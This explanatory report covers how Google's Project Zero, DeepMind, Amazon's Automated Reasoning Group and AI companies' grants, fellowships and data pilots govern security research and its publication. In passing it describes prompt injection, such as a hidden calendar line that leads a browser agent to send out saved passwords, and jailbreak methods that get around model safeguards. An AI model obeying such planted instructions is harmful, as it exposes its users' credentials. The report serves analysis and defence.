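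Project Zero weighs this small risk against the benefit of faster repairs. It says that one vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates. It doesn't name either company, and some of the improvement might have happened without deadlines. But the contrast with the previous decade is large enough that the deadlines probably caused much of the improvement.

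AI has weakened part of this reply. Project Zero's argument depended on the difficulty of turning a report into a working attack, and Silvanovich now writes that AI has made exploiting flaws much faster. Publishing an unpatched flaw is therefore more dangerous than when the team wrote the FAQ. Keeping it secret is also less useful, because attackers are more likely to find it themselves. It is hard to say which effect is larger, and this probably varies by flaw.

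Before changing the rule, Project Zero consulted the vendors to which it reports the most flaws. According to Silvanovich, their main concern was that a sudden change would give attackers unfixed flaws to exploit while vendors were still improving their processes. They also feared that companies would fix flaws that had a deadline before more serious flaws that did not, and that vendors unable to meet the deadline might stop trying. Project Zero accepted that delay still has some short-term benefit, and decided to shorten the period in stages.

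The later stages will be demanding. In the 2026 log, vendors had dealt with 57 reports, closing 36 within 60 days and only 19 within 30. At that pace, the 2027 rule would have made more than a third of these flaws public before they were repaired, and the 2028 rule two thirds. Vendors will presumably speed up, partly by using AI to write and test repairs. If they don't, Project Zero will have to choose between exposing many users and postponing its deadline.

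### Big Sleep

Google DeepMind and Project Zero also work together on Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for flaws in software. Big Sleep has its own public tracker, and Willis announced in 2025 that it would join the trial of early announcements. Its research reaches users unusually directly. When the agent finds a flaw in another organisation's software, the report goes to that vendor, and everyone who installs the vendor's next update benefits. The researchers do not first need to persuade a Google product team to adopt their work, whereas Perplexity's researchers must persuade their own company's engineers.

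Project Zero logged 43 reports from January to July 2026 and 64 from August to October. Silvanovich attributes the growth to language models but does not single out Big Sleep. That agent has a separate tracker, so its discoveries may be additional to these 107 reports.

The collaboration follows a rule that sets a deadline for telling the public about flaws DeepMind's agent finds in other people's code, but publication of weaknesses that DeepMind's researchers find in AI models depends on their managers.

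### Tighter review at Google DeepMind

In March 2025 Nicholas Carlini, a well-known researcher on attacks against machine learning, left Google DeepMind after seven years. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) wrote that getting papers approved had become "considerably more difficult" and that he could no longer do his most important work effectively. He blamed the laboratory's leadership and praised his immediate managers. Outsiders might not have noticed the difficulty because he kept publishing. He said he had managed this only by forcing his way through, "regardless of what the rules say", which a junior researcher could hardly have done.

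Carlini also objected to how the approval process changed the text of papers. He wanted scientific papers to be free of the "puff" of a press release and the hedging of a legal document. This interference is harder to detect than a blocked paper because readers have no way of knowing that an earlier draft was more blunt.

About a month later, the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had tightened its review. The newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The changes included a tougher internal process and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI, according to Nolan's *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (2026). One researcher told the newspaper that being unable to publish was "a career killer",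 as quoted in ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*.

The most serious allegations concerned unpublished papers. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* summarises a Financial Times report that DeepMind had held back work in which Google's own models performed worse and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. ITdaily adds that managers blocked some papers on vulnerabilities in other AI systems because they did not want to appear "hostile".

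DeepMind responded that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field. ITdaily reports that the company acknowledged a change of policy and said it still shared a great deal of research. The company does not address the alleged blocking of papers on rivals' weaknesses in either account.

Carlini's post makes the general claim of stricter review fairly convincing because he wrote it under his own name, from direct experience, and before the newspaper's report. Carlini, who was moving to a competitor, Anthropic, chose not to publish the details of his complaints, so his post does not confirm any particular case. Only anonymous sources support the allegation about OpenAI's models.

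### What is known of the policy in 2026

Nolan's August 2026 article still relies on the 2025 report for the terms of the policy and mentions no later relaxation. It also describes a possible drawback for Google. The data company Zeki found that DeepMind's share of research and advanced-engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa had fallen from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26. Worldwide, DeepMind was hiring about two such people for each one who left, down from about 12 in 2023. A quarter of those who had left in the past year went to Anthropic.

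Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, pointed out that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules. This is weak evidence that the rules caused it, because rivals were also offering large pay packages and shares that might soon become very valuable, and DeepMind was moving staff from open-ended science to its Gemini models. But the rules give researchers who want to publish another reason to leave. Carlini, for one, joined Anthropic after hearing that it regarded safety research as something to share rather than a competitive advantage, though he acknowledged that he had received assurances that others might not get.

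In August, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis gave up daily control of the company to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took charge of operations. The same year, Google moved its 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into its global affairs department, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. Critics feared that the team would lose access, independence and some of its ability to detect threats. OpenAI did almost the reverse when it merged its safety teams with research, which also raised worries about independence.

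International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that some DeepMind staff in London have contracts barring them from criticising Google even after they leave. The newspaper reviewed one such contract and interviewed two current employees. Google says it does not enforce these restrictions against former employees and has changed the terms for new ones. The employees want the clause deleted from existing contracts too, since an executive's assurance could change. The clause could discourage former employees from describing how DeepMind reviewed papers, although it does not govern the review itself.

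### What a public rule protects

The main advantage of a public rule is that researchers do not need permission to publish. Project Zero publishes automatically unless somebody obtains an exception, whereas a DeepMind paper stays private until managers approve it. Project Zero's FAQ lists ten flaws, out of about 2,100, for which Google extended the deadline. Google Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* counts these as five occasions in 12 years and requires a public record of each.

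A rule also lets outsiders check whether the company keeps its promise, for example by looking up the overdue Pixel flaws and counting the days. They can't count the papers that DeepMind's managers have delayed or refused, so the company's statement that it still publishes a lot of research could be true but reveal little about the papers that matter most.

Publishing a competitor's weaknesses can also appear hostile. Project Zero regularly publishes weaknesses in Apple's and Microsoft's products, and those companies know that it does the same to Google. A DeepMind manager who approves a paper on ChatGPT's weaknesses makes an individual choice, and OpenAI might well take it as an attack. If DeepMind published all such findings after a fixed period, including those about Gemini, its managers would not have to make that choice and OpenAI would have less reason to resent the publication.

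The protection has limits. Project Zero's policy pages do not name the executive its head reports to or guarantee the team a budget. Google could presumably shrink or close the team without breaking the disclosure rule, and it can also change the rule, as it has several times since 2020. But Google announced the latest reductions in the deadline months before they take effect, and any attempt to exempt its own products would be just as visible.

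DeepMind could not copy the rule for all its papers, because a paper on training methods may contain far more than a flaw report that helps a competitor build a better product. Carlini accepts that companies keep their work on training better models and designing products private, but his complaint is about security research. A sensible compromise would be for DeepMind to keep its discretion over papers on new methods and set a maximum delay for papers on the weaknesses of models. Even a delay of six months, twice Project Zero's current period, would be much better than an open-ended refusal, provided the limit applied to every such paper.

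### Findings that no deadline fits

A deadline works best when one vendor can repair a specific flaw. Some findings about AI agents meet this condition. For example, if a hidden line in a calendar invitation makes a browser agent send out saved passwords, the company can block the agent's access to passwords within days, even if it cannot stop the model from obeying hidden instructions. Silvanovich mentions such temporary measures, including disabling part of a program, as an increasingly common alternative to conventional repairs.

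The general weakness behind prompt injection, however, has no complete repair, so a deadline cannot encourage one. A researcher who discovers a new technique that works on most models also has no single vendor to tell. Project Zero normally does not share its reports with third parties, because it has found that wider sharing leads to leaks and slower repairs. If a technique affected a dozen AI companies, Project Zero would have to accept those risks or leave most of the companies uninformed.

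The closest precedent is probably Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in the design of processors. They affected so many products that Google extended the disclosure deadline to 216 days, and Project Zero says it will continue to allow rare exceptions. Processors are eventually replaced, but a developer that has released a model's weights for download cannot recall the copies people already have, even if it publishes a safer version. Waiting 90 or 216 days to disclose a flaw would leave those copies as vulnerable as before.

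Another difficult case is a finding that is dangerous in itself, such as a method for getting a model to explain how to make a biological weapon. The company can block the method in its own product, but publishing the details might still help someone use it on another model. A case-by-case decision is hard to avoid here, but it would be more trustworthy if outsiders took part and the company disclosed that it was withholding something, much as Project Zero announces a flaw before revealing the details.

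A deadline would not suit a paper that finds Gemini less secure than a rival model. Such a comparison need not give attackers any instructions, so users gain nothing from a delay, and the researchers need only the right to publish it.

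## Amazon's Automated Reasoning Group and its part-time professors

Amazon's Automated Reasoning Group mostly tries to prove that software cannot contain a particular kind of flaw, whereas Project Zero looks for flaws. The group belongs to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out storage and computing power. It has about ten years of results, many of them in products that customers use every day. It relies on professors who have kept their university posts, an arrangement that academics have argued over for years.

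Byron Cook founded the group after joining Amazon in December 2014 (TWIML's *Byron Cook*) or 2015 (Columbia Engineering). Cook had earlier contributed to Microsoft's Static Driver Verifier, which checks the small programs that run keyboards, video cards and other devices. Cook's best-known research tool, Terminator, tried to prove that a program would eventually finish. Mathematicians had known since the 1930s that no method can settle this question for every program, and DARPA's *Byron Cook* describes a prevailing view that automatic proofs of this type were impossible. Terminator succeeded for many real programs by improving its best guess at a proof after each failed attempt.

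### Proof instead of testing

Automated reasoning uses software to find and check proofs in mathematical logic. A proof covers every possible case, including those that nobody has tested. In an interview on the AWS Security Blog, Cook compared this with Euclid's proof of the Pythagorean theorem, which holds for every right-angled triangle.

Early on, the group applied the idea to access rules. AWS customers keep files in "buckets" and write policies that state who may do what with them. AWS grants a request only if at least one "allow" statement matches it and no "deny" statement does. Long policies are hard to read because any statement can change the effect of another. Some customers wrote scripts to search for suspicious patterns, such as a wildcard that stands for "everyone", but these missed cases. Others tried to list every possible request, but there were far too many.

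Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, illustrate a better method with a university course that keeps an exam and its answers in a folder called cs240. One policy allows everyone to read everything in the folder, but denies students the answers. Let *p* be the person who makes a request, *a* the action and *r* the file. In slightly simplified form, the policy becomes a formula that is true whenever AWS would grant the request:

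Y = (*a* is "read" AND *r* is in cs240) AND NOT (*a* is "read" AND *p* is a student AND *r* is the answers)

To find out whether an outsider can read anything, one adds a description of an outsider:

Y AND *a* is "read" AND *p* is not a student AND *p* is not a teaching assistant

A solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, quickly finds a solution: *p* is a stranger, *a* is "read" and *r* is the answers. The allow statement matches because the file is in the folder, and the deny statement doesn't match because the stranger is not a student. The policy therefore lets anyone in the world except the students read the answers, which is presumably the opposite of what the professor wanted.

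The other policy names the people it trusts:

X = (*a* is "read" AND *p* is a student AND *r* is the exam) OR (*a* is "read" AND *p* is a teaching assistant AND *r* is the exam or the answers)

Both halves of X require *p* to be a student or a teaching assistant, and the description of an outsider rules out both, so no values can make the combined formula true. The solver returns "unsatisfiable", which proves that no outsider can read either file.

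The same method can compare two policies. Policy X is no more permissive than policy Y if no request satisfies "X AND NOT Y". A customer can therefore write a security requirement as a policy, without learning a separate mathematical notation, and check whether the real policy ever permits more. For example, the requirement could be a policy that allows reading only from the university's own network.

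Real policies can be much more misleading. In another of Backes and colleagues' examples, a customer wants a message queue to accept messages from only one source. A condition that the source must equal "mytopic" achieves this. A very similar condition, with the prefix "ForAllValues", checks the source only if the request names one, so anyone can send messages by leaving the source out. The group's tool marked the first policy as safe and the second as open to the world.

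### How Zelkova grew

That tool is called Zelkova. It translates policies into formulas and passes them to SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers, which can reason about text, dates and IP addresses as well as plain logic (*Proving security at scale with automated reasoning*, 2019). By 2018 AWS services called Zelkova between a few million and tens of millions of times a day. Amazon's storage service, S3, used it to label each bucket "Public" or "Not Public", and the company's security team used it to scan Amazon's own accounts. A later talk, *Zelkova*, reports more than a billion solver queries a day five years after the launch. Whalen, in *SAT and SMT Solving at Cloud Scale*, gives a similar figure for all of AWS's uses of such solvers. Analysing one policy can require many queries, so the number of analyses customers request is smaller.

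The first difficulty was speed, because no known method solves the general problem quickly in every case. Zelkova nevertheless answered 99% of a sample of a million policy questions within 160 milliseconds. It runs several solvers at once and takes the first answer. Z3 answered first about 96% of the time, and CVC4 did so in most of the other cases. The group also built an extension of Z3 for awkward text patterns. Among a million questions for which a matching request existed, the extension was fastest on only 525, but the other solvers would often never have finished these. At ten million such questions a day, the extension would be fastest on more than 5,000.

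Explaining the results took longer. Zelkova originally answered a built-in check with true or false. The solver might have found a specific request that would get through, but Backes and colleagues left showing it to the user for future work. Someone also had to define acceptable access in advance, which few customers know how to do. *Access Control Verification for Everyone* describes a later service, IAM Access Analyzer, which instead works out who has access and then asks the customer which access was intended.

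Amazon took a couple of years to arrive at this design, which gives up some accuracy for readability. The findings cover all the access a policy allows, but they may overstate it. For one sample policy, Access Analyzer produces three short findings, including "anyone in organisation 2 has access". This is slightly too broad, because the policy denies access to members of that organisation who connect from a certain network. Including that exception would make the finding harder to read.

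Amazon also wanted customers to be able to block all public access with one click, so it had to define "public" without asking them anything. According to *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (2024), AWS extracts the accounts, networks and users that a policy names, treats them as trusted, and considers any access beyond them public. If a customer types the wrong account number, Zelkova can correctly prove that the bucket is not public under this definition, even though a stranger's account can read everything in it.

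Upgrading the solver caused a problem that a research prototype would not have had. Amazon planned to replace CVC4 with its successor, cvc5, and compared them on about 15,000 of the slower queries. cvc5 solved some that CVC4 could not, but exceeded the 30-second limit on others that CVC4 had solved. When a check runs out of time, the cautious response is to treat the bucket as public and block access to it. An upgrade could therefore lock customers out of their own data even though they had changed nothing. Some smart locks depend on the same checks, so a slow solver could leave someone unable to enter their home.

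Amazon and the solver's developers repaired the fault, but CVC4 remained about twice as fast on many easier queries. In the end Amazon kept CVC4 and added cvc5 to the group of solvers, so it now has to maintain more versions and be able to trust each of them. If a solver wrongly reports that an outsider's request would succeed, engineers can catch the mistake by checking that request against the policy, but a wrong report that no such request exists is a false proof of security. Amazon has therefore pressed solver developers to make their programs output proofs that separate software can check.

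### Checking the answers of AI models

In 2025 AWS released "automated reasoning checks" in Bedrock, the service its customers use to access AI models. In an interview with Werner (2026), *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI systems*, Cook said the feature "can verify accuracy by up to 99%".

Suppose an airline refunds unused tickets within 30 days of purchase. A language model translates this policy into logical rules, which the airline's staff review. A customer asks the airline's chatbot about an unused ticket bought 45 days ago, and the chatbot promises a refund. The exchange is then translated into "days since purchase = 45" and "refund = yes". A solver finds that these statements contradict the rules, and the airline can block the answer.

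The solver's step is exact, but the translations can introduce errors. If the model takes "within 30 days" to mean 30 days from the flight when the rule means something else, the solver's answer will follow logically from a misreading. Cook described reliable translation from ordinary language into formal rules as one of the field's biggest challenges. Another is that people often disagree about what a rule means. Amazon's staff, for example, had trouble agreeing on the details of the AWS policy language.

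Cook did not explain in the interview how Amazon had measured the 99%, or exactly what it measures. Different measures could imply very different error rates. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong. If the checks catch 99% of wrong answers, on average fewer than one gets through. If 99% of all the checks' verdicts are correct, ten are mistaken, and in the worst case the checks approve ten wrong answers, a fifth of all the wrong ones. "Up to" also suggests that 99% was the best result, not a typical one. On this evidence, the Bedrock figure is closer to advertising than to a research result. BrowseSafe is a much less ambitious tool, but Perplexity published its test pages and error rates, so outsiders could find its weaknesses.

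An imperfect check can still be very useful. AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, has pointed out that an agent with an error rate of 0.1% per step would complete a 1,000-step task correctly only about 35% of the time (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents*). (The figure is nearer 37%.) An agent with a 1% error rate would almost never finish correctly. If a check caught 99% of those errors, the agent would complete all 1,000 steps without an undetected error about 90% of the time. This assumes that the check's failures are unrelated to the agent's, but in practice an ambiguous rule might well cause errors in both.

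In December 2026 AWS announced Greenlight, which applies the same approach to AI agents. Customers write rules in plain language, and the service converts them into fixed limits on an agent's actions. It also looks for gaps and conflicts, including permissions that seem harmless separately but together allow something unintended (Millward, 2026, *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*). Amazon's chief security officer, Steve Schmidt, told SiliconANGLE that most customers' most important rules concern their data, and that proving whether data is accessible is "actually really hard" in complex systems (Knight, 2026, *Why math proofs are becoming essential as AI attacks speed up*).

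Greenlight resembles the last layer of defence that Perplexity's researchers recommended to NIST. A hidden instruction may still fool the agent, but the agent can't exceed the permissions the rules give it.

### Research that customers ask for

Cook has said the group's purpose is to make AWS more secure and help its customers build securely. This is close to Perplexity's promise to protect its users, and narrower than the Anthropic Institute's aim of informing the public. Cook said of the group's funding, "The customers ask us to do this work, and thus it gets funded," and added that this had not been true at previous employers.

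Customer demand probably protects the group better than OpenAI's promise of computing power protected its Superalignment team. Amazon could still close the group, but it would have to find other people to maintain the checks that S3 and many other services depend on. The disadvantage is that customers pay for assurance and are unlikely to ask for a paper showing that an AWS product is less secure than a competitor's. A researcher who wanted to write such a paper could not use customer demand to justify it.

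The group's research goes directly into AWS products. Cook's group and its colleagues have proved properties of AWS's cryptography, its networking and the software that separates one customer's virtual machines from another's. *Developing provably correct Rust code with Verus* (Parno, 2026) describes proofs for key components of the Nitro Isolation Engine, which keeps those virtual machines separate. Such proofs have become more useful as AI agents write more code, because Amazon can rerun the existing checks on whatever the agents change.

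Amazon also looks for faults in other organisations' software. In *Project C2*, Brooker (2026) reports that language models combined with automated reasoning found more than 800 bugs in 22 popular open-source projects, and that AWS shared fixes with the maintainers. Most of the bugs involve rare timing problems. For example, in Paxos, a method by which computers agree on a value, three machines can process a single round in over 90,000 different orders, and an ordinary test covers very few of them. Brooker does not present the bugs as ones that attackers use to break into systems. AWS also had a commercial interest in the work, as Anthropic did in its work on Firefox, because it opened the technique to selected customers at the same time.

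Cook does not say in either interview which executive he reports to or who approves the group's papers. The group and its colleagues publish regularly and have been frank about technical setbacks such as the solver upgrade, but a paper about exposed customer data would be a harder test of their openness. Proofs partly make up for this uncertainty, because anyone who has the code, the specification and the proof can check the result without trusting Amazon. Customers still have to trust the company when the code is private.

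### Amazon Scholars

Under the Amazon Scholars scheme, professors work part time for the company and keep their university posts. One of them is Clark Barrett, a computer scientist at Stanford University. At a conference in Oxford in July 2018, Barrett heard Cook describe how Amazon used cvc, a family of open-source solvers on which Barrett had worked for almost 20 years. Amazon's research awards then funded Barrett's laboratory, and Barrett became an Amazon Scholar in 2023. *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers* reports that cvc5 performs about a billion checks across AWS every day.

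Cvc5 is open source, so Stanford, Amazon and Amazon's competitors can all use improvements to it. Students can publish their work on it without revealing anything about a customer. Amazon provides difficult real queries that a university could not easily collect.

Like Ninghui Li's leave from Purdue, work on private systems raises questions about who owns an invention and who may hold back a paper. The Scholars' individual contracts are private, so outsiders cannot tell whether a Scholar who found a serious weakness in AWS could publish it without Amazon's permission.

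Cook has even more roles to reconcile. Cook is an Amazon vice president and a professor at University College London, and in October 2024 joined DARPA, the US defence research agency, as a part-time programme manager through a pilot scheme for people from private companies. DARPA's programme managers help decide which research it supports, and Cook's stated interests at the agency include automated reasoning, a field in which Amazon sells products. Cook is as well qualified as anyone to judge that research, but the government would need firm rules on which decisions Cook must leave to others, like those Paul Christiano's agency adopted when Christiano joined OpenAI's board.

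### The dispute over dual appointments

The best-known argument over such posts took place in 2018, when companies were hiring many AI professors. Facebook promoted dual appointments, which it called "dual affiliation". According to Axios' *A feud atop AI's commanding heights* (2018), Facebook had hired at least a dozen AI researchers on these terms. Its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, spent 80% of his time at the company and was also a professor at New York University.

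Benjamin Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, replied with a blog post, "You Cannot Serve Two Masters", written with David Forsyth and Alexei Efros. They argued that dual affiliation harms students and holds back research and innovation.

One concern is that professors who also work for a company have too little time for their students. A professor who gives a company 80% of the week has one day left for the university. Split among five doctoral students, that day gives each about an hour and a half, if the professor does no teaching or committee work. The adviser may also steer students towards the company's problems, but they may gain access to data, computing power and future employers. Jitendra Malik, a Berkeley professor who had joined Facebook that year, spent most of his time at the company and continued to advise students.

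Malik also disputed the claim that company research is less free. Researchers at Facebook chose their own topics, Malik told Axios, and the company did not stop them from publishing results that reflected badly on it. They also spent less time applying for grants, which takes up much of an academic's year. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, was more sceptical and said that people in industrial laboratories are "also accountable to the corporation". As an example of how this affects research, Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon University said that an academic might ask how social media changes the way people think, while a social media company might ask whether people who post sad things use its product for longer.

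Later events have supported the sceptics' doubts about publication. Malik was describing one company at one time, and a company can restrict publication without changing a professor's contract. By 2025 Google DeepMind, which also had a strong academic reputation, had made its review of papers much stricter.

The loss of independent critics is harder to measure and, for security, may matter most. Regulators, courts and journalists need experts who understand a company's systems but don't depend on the company, and these are the people it most wants to hire. Facebook said it avoided taking too many researchers from any one department, which helps keep departments running but doesn't preserve the supply of critics across the field. A security professor with a dual appointment can still attack competitors' products, but may need the company's permission to publish an attack on its own.

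There are also good arguments for joint posts. Matthews (2018), in *Is the academy too close to Silicon Valley?*, asked whether they might be an ethically defensible way for universities and technology companies to work together after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a University of Cambridge neuroscientist passed data from tens of millions of Facebook profiles to the political consultancy's parent company. With a formal joint post, everyone at least knows whom the professor works for. And if universities forbid such posts, some professors will leave altogether, and their students will lose them.

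Etzioni proposed splitting the time equally instead of 80–20. Students would get more attention, but a professor employed half-time by a company would still have reason to please it. The critics Axios interviewed preferred that companies pay for endowed chairs, fellowships and grants. Ninghui Li's part-time leave from Purdue and the Scholars scheme are both versions of the arrangement these critics disliked, and how strongly their objections apply depends largely on how each professor divides the week.

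### What the citation record adds

The most systematic evidence comes from *I, Google* (Yue, 2023), which identified 3,965 AI researchers with both a university and a company affiliation, and 77,847 papers by them. At leading AI conferences, papers with corporate involvement averaged 115 citations, compared with 38 for papers without it. Most of this gap arises because companies hire people whose work is already highly cited. To account for this, Yue compared papers that the same person wrote with a university team and with a company team. Company involvement still increased citations by 12% to 44%, depending on the method, and made a paper 54% more likely to be among the most cited 5%.

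Yue attributes the gain to resources. It was larger at companies that published more research, which presumably had more computing power, data and engineers to offer. One of Yue's examples is Geoffrey Hinton, who took leave from the University of Toronto to join Google. Nearly a decade earlier, researchers at Cornell University had worked out how to compress a large AI model into a smaller one. Hinton's team used Google's data and computers to show that the idea worked for neural networks at scale, and their paper has received more than 14,000 citations.

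If citations are a fair measure of research's value, these results count against the claim that dual affiliation holds research back. But companies promote their papers, which can inflate citations, and a company that blocks its weaker or more awkward papers will raise the average for those it publishes. The study also covers AI research in general, so it may not apply to security, where a paper can be valuable because it leads one company to fix one flaw.

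Yue also found support for the critics. When the same researchers worked with companies, they moved towards commercially useful subjects such as engineering and language processing, and away from medicine, biochemistry and physics. This can happen without anyone forbidding a topic, because a company chooses the team, the data and the tools, and most researchers will sensibly work on whatever those make easiest. Neither side had figures like these in 2018. The figures don't address the objection about students, because citation counts do not record how often a professor was available to students.

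## Grants, data access and outside review for academics who stay at universities

The critics of dual appointments wanted companies to support professors without employing them. AI companies now do this by funding grants and fellowships, letting outsiders study their data, admitting evaluators to their offices and asking independent experts to judge their results. In each case the company still controls part of the research.

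| Arrangement | Who picks the question | Who holds the data | Who pays | Who may stop publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security grants | The applicant, though OpenAI picks the winners | Usually the grantee | OpenAI, in money or credits | Usually nobody, under university rules |
| Company fellowships | The fellow and a company mentor, within the company's priorities | The fellow, who works with public tools | The company | Neither company mentions a veto |
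| Anthropic's data pilot | The researchers | Anthropic | Anthropic, for the data collection | Anthropic, on four grounds |
| Embedded assessment, as proposed | The evaluator, within an agreed scope | The company | The contract has to settle this | The company may redact sensitive details |
| Review of Anthropic's lattice papers | Anthropic, by choosing what to send | Anthropic, until it published the papers | Nobody, as far as is known | Nobody, for the reviewers' own verdict |

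### OpenAI's security grants

OpenAI began its Cybersecurity Grant Program in 2023 with $1 million. By June 2024 the program had received more than 600 applications. OpenAI's *Empowering defenders through our Cybersecurity Grant Program* (2024) describes eight funded projects, five of them at universities. David Wagner's laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, was developing defences against prompt injection. At Dartmouth, Adam Breuer's group was looking for a cheaper way to stop attackers from reconstructing a model's private training data. A team at Boston University was trying to make language models better at finding and repairing vulnerable code.

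Prompt injection is a serious threat to OpenAI's own agents, so the company and Wagner's laboratory had similar aims. Their interests could diverge if a paper showed that OpenAI's defences fail. OpenAI probably could not have stopped such a paper, because the University of California generally refuses research contracts that let a sponsor forbid publication, but the company could have declined to fund the next one. In its announcement, OpenAI did not disclose the size or terms of Wagner's grant or name any paper that had come out of it.

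In April 2026 OpenAI committed $10 million to the programme, this time in API credits (prepaid use of its models). The first four recipients named in its *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) are all companies: Socket, Semgrep, Calif and Trail of Bits. OpenAI said it wanted more teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. The programme is ten times larger than at the start, but these first recipients suggest that less of it may be going to universities.

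Credits are also less useful to universities than money. They cannot pay a doctoral student, and a laboratory that wants to compare OpenAI's models with a competitor's needs other funds for half of the work. But access to a strong model can be very useful to teams that look for flaws. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI signs AI safety research deal with Poland’s NASK institute*, reports that Poland's national cyberattack response team used OpenAI cyber models received through Daybreak to help find six flaws in router software. The manufacturer has since fixed all six.

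### Fellowships and recruitment

The OpenAI Safety Fellowship, which OpenAI (2026) announced in April, runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Fellows choose a safety problem, ideally in one of the company's priority areas, such as agent oversight or severe misuse. They receive a monthly stipend, computing support, an OpenAI mentor and workspace in Berkeley, but no access to OpenAI's internal systems. By the end they should produce a substantial output, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset.

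OpenAI announced its safety fellowship hours after The New Yorker reported that the company had dissolved its superalignment and AGI-readiness teams, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026). The timing may be a coincidence, since such a programme takes months to prepare. Fellows are a poor substitute for an internal team. They cannot examine an unreleased model, and Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* notes that OpenAI did not explain how their findings would influence product decisions.

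Anthropic's programme is older and its terms are clearer. In an advert for security fellows to start in May and July 2026, Anthropic offered $3,850 a week for four months of full-time work, plus about $15,000 a month for computing. That comes to roughly $67,000 in pay and $60,000 in computing for each fellow. Over a full year the pay would be about $200,000, not far below the bottom of the range in Perplexity's advert. Most of the listed mentors do security work on the Frontier Red Team, including Nicholas Carlini, who left Google DeepMind partly because of its review of papers.

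Projects must fit Anthropic's research priorities. Fellows mostly use openly available models and public interfaces and aim to publish their results, so the company has few secrets to protect and therefore little reason to delay a paper. Anthropic stated in the advert that over 80% of fellows in previous cohorts had produced papers. A later version of the text, on the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* page, gives that figure for "one of our earlier cohorts", so it may not be typical.

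Over 40% of fellows in earlier cohorts received a full-time offer from Anthropic. The fellowship is therefore partly a way to recruit staff, and a fellow who wants a job has a reason to avoid topics that would embarrass the company. It is also not really designed for established academics. A professor would need leave to work 40 hours a week for four months, and applicants need neither a doctorate nor published papers, according to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026). The programme probably increases the number of people who can do security research, but many of them will go on to work for Anthropic and so cannot be independent critics of it.

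### How outsiders studied Claude's users

Fellows at both companies work mainly with tools that other outsiders could also obtain. In 2026 Anthropic tried giving outsiders information about real conversations with Claude, which they could not get elsewhere. It chose three groups it already knew: Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab and the nonprofit METR. The company believes no outsiders had previously run public, independent studies of an AI company's own usage data, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026).

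The researchers used a tool called Anthropic Insights to study conversations without seeing any of them. Claude reads a sample of conversations and answers the researchers' questions about each one, such as what task the user is working on. The tool counts numerical and multiple-choice answers. It groups similar open-ended answers into clusters, and Claude writes a short description of each. The tool drops any cluster with too few conversations or users.

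Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the procedure:

1. Each group proposed a study and wrote its questions. Anthropic's Societal Impacts team helped to phrase them so that the tool could use them.
2. The groups tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and revised them.
3. Anthropic's legal and privacy staff reviewed the final questions.
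4. Anthropic ran the tool on about 250,000 conversations for each group, all from April and May 2026, and paid for the runs.
5. Its staff read every cluster description and removed or edited some before handing over the results.
6. The groups had about 60 days to analyse the results and send Anthropic a draft.

The contracts limited Anthropic's review to four subjects: users' privacy, information that could help people break its usage rules, its own confidential information, and the accuracy of the research. Otherwise the groups could publish whatever they found, even if it was inconvenient for the company. Anthropic asked only for corrections to how the drafts described the tool.

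Of the four grounds, confidential information is the easiest to abuse, because a company can largely decide for itself what is confidential. Anthropic later used a similar right to remove most of the best evidence from METR's study of research speed. Such abuse was less of a risk in the data pilot, because summaries of users' conversations contain few of Anthropic's trade secrets.

The company removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters it reviewed for each group, and told the researchers why each time. It let them see most evidence of misuse but withheld descriptions of how users had got around Claude's safeguards. The Oxford percentage excludes one entire question, whose answers Anthropic withheld because it suspected that poor wording had made the clusters misleading. The company's summary figure of "less than 5%" therefore understates what the Oxford group lost, though the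 decision to withhold those answers may well have been right.

Anthropic also published the exact results each group received. Other researchers can use these to repeat the analysis, but they cannot check Claude's answers against the conversations.

### What the three groups found

The Stanford group found that in over half of the conversations, people gave Claude tasks that affect others or are hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such tasks for themselves. Users set the direction in nearly three quarters of conversations, and they usually adapted Claude's output instead of copying it. Misunderstandings were common, but users often responded by explaining more clearly what they wanted.

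The other two groups have released only early results. Researchers at Oxford found that users were more positive when Claude was warm and more likely to push back when it refused or disagreed. Claude's manner may not have caused the users' mood, because a cheerful user may also bring out a warmer reply. They also found that patterns of absorption, frustration and enjoyment resembled those in a separate study of ordinary web browsing.

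METR's early results suggest that newer Claude models save programmers considerably more time than older ones. METR estimates the saving by asking Claude how long a task would have taken without AI and comparing that with the time the task actually took. In an earlier study of developers, Claude's estimates correlated with the real times. But correlation is a weak check here, because if Claude's estimates were always twice the true time, the correlation would be perfect and the estimated savings would be much too high.

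None of these findings is especially embarrassing for Anthropic, so its promise to accept inconvenient ones still awaits a serious test.

### Limits that Anthropic admits

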